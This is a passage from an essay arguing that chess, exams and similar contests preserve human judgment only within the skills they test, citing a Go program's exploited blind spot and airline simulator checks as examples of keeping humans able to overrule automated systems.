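Status has a better record than law or markets of producing real human thought. Gukesh's judgment in chess passes the counterfactual test on every move, because if he judged differently, he would play a different move. No insurer or court in the earlier sections can show anything comparable about its reviewers.

But his moves decide only who wins a chess match, not who gets a loan, a diagnosis or a prison sentence. The ban on engines probably survives partly because a worse move hurts only the player who makes it. A hospital that banned AI to make its doctors' work more impressive would harm its patients, and few people would admire it. A society could therefore have packed chess halls and strict exams while deferring to AI in every decision that affects anyone's life.

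The best reply is that contests and exams keep people able to judge, so that someone can step in or object when an AI is wrong. Two cases partly support this. Church took his solution of the Napoleonic cipher to Tomokiyo, whose years of practice as an amateur qualified him to check it. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best Go programs by surrounding its stones in a way that it failed to recognise as dangerous. A person without years of practice could not have done that, though another computer program had discovered the weakness.

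Both examples also show the limits of the reply. Checking a cipher is unusually easy, because a correct key turns nonsense into readable French. The historian Benjamin Breen considers this kind of clear test the most important condition for using AI on historical problems (*AI labs need to start funding historical research*, 2026), but there is no such test for whether a court should grant bail. Skill is also largely limited to the activity people practise. Chess will keep producing people who can judge chess, but Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, who have reviewed experiments on teaching chess to children, found little good evidence that it improves their thinking about anything else.

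Contests would protect judgment more directly if they tested the skills that important decisions require. Airlines come closest to doing this. Their pilots must show in a simulator, usually every six months, that they can handle an aircraft when its systems fail, and those who can't may not fly passengers. The test maintains a skill that pilots seldom need, and it works because regulators demand it and airlines pay for it. Millions of people practise chess unpaid, but hardly anyone would read insurance files that way. An insurer that wanted doctors skilled enough to overrule its software would therefore have to pay them to practise and give them the authority to overrule it.
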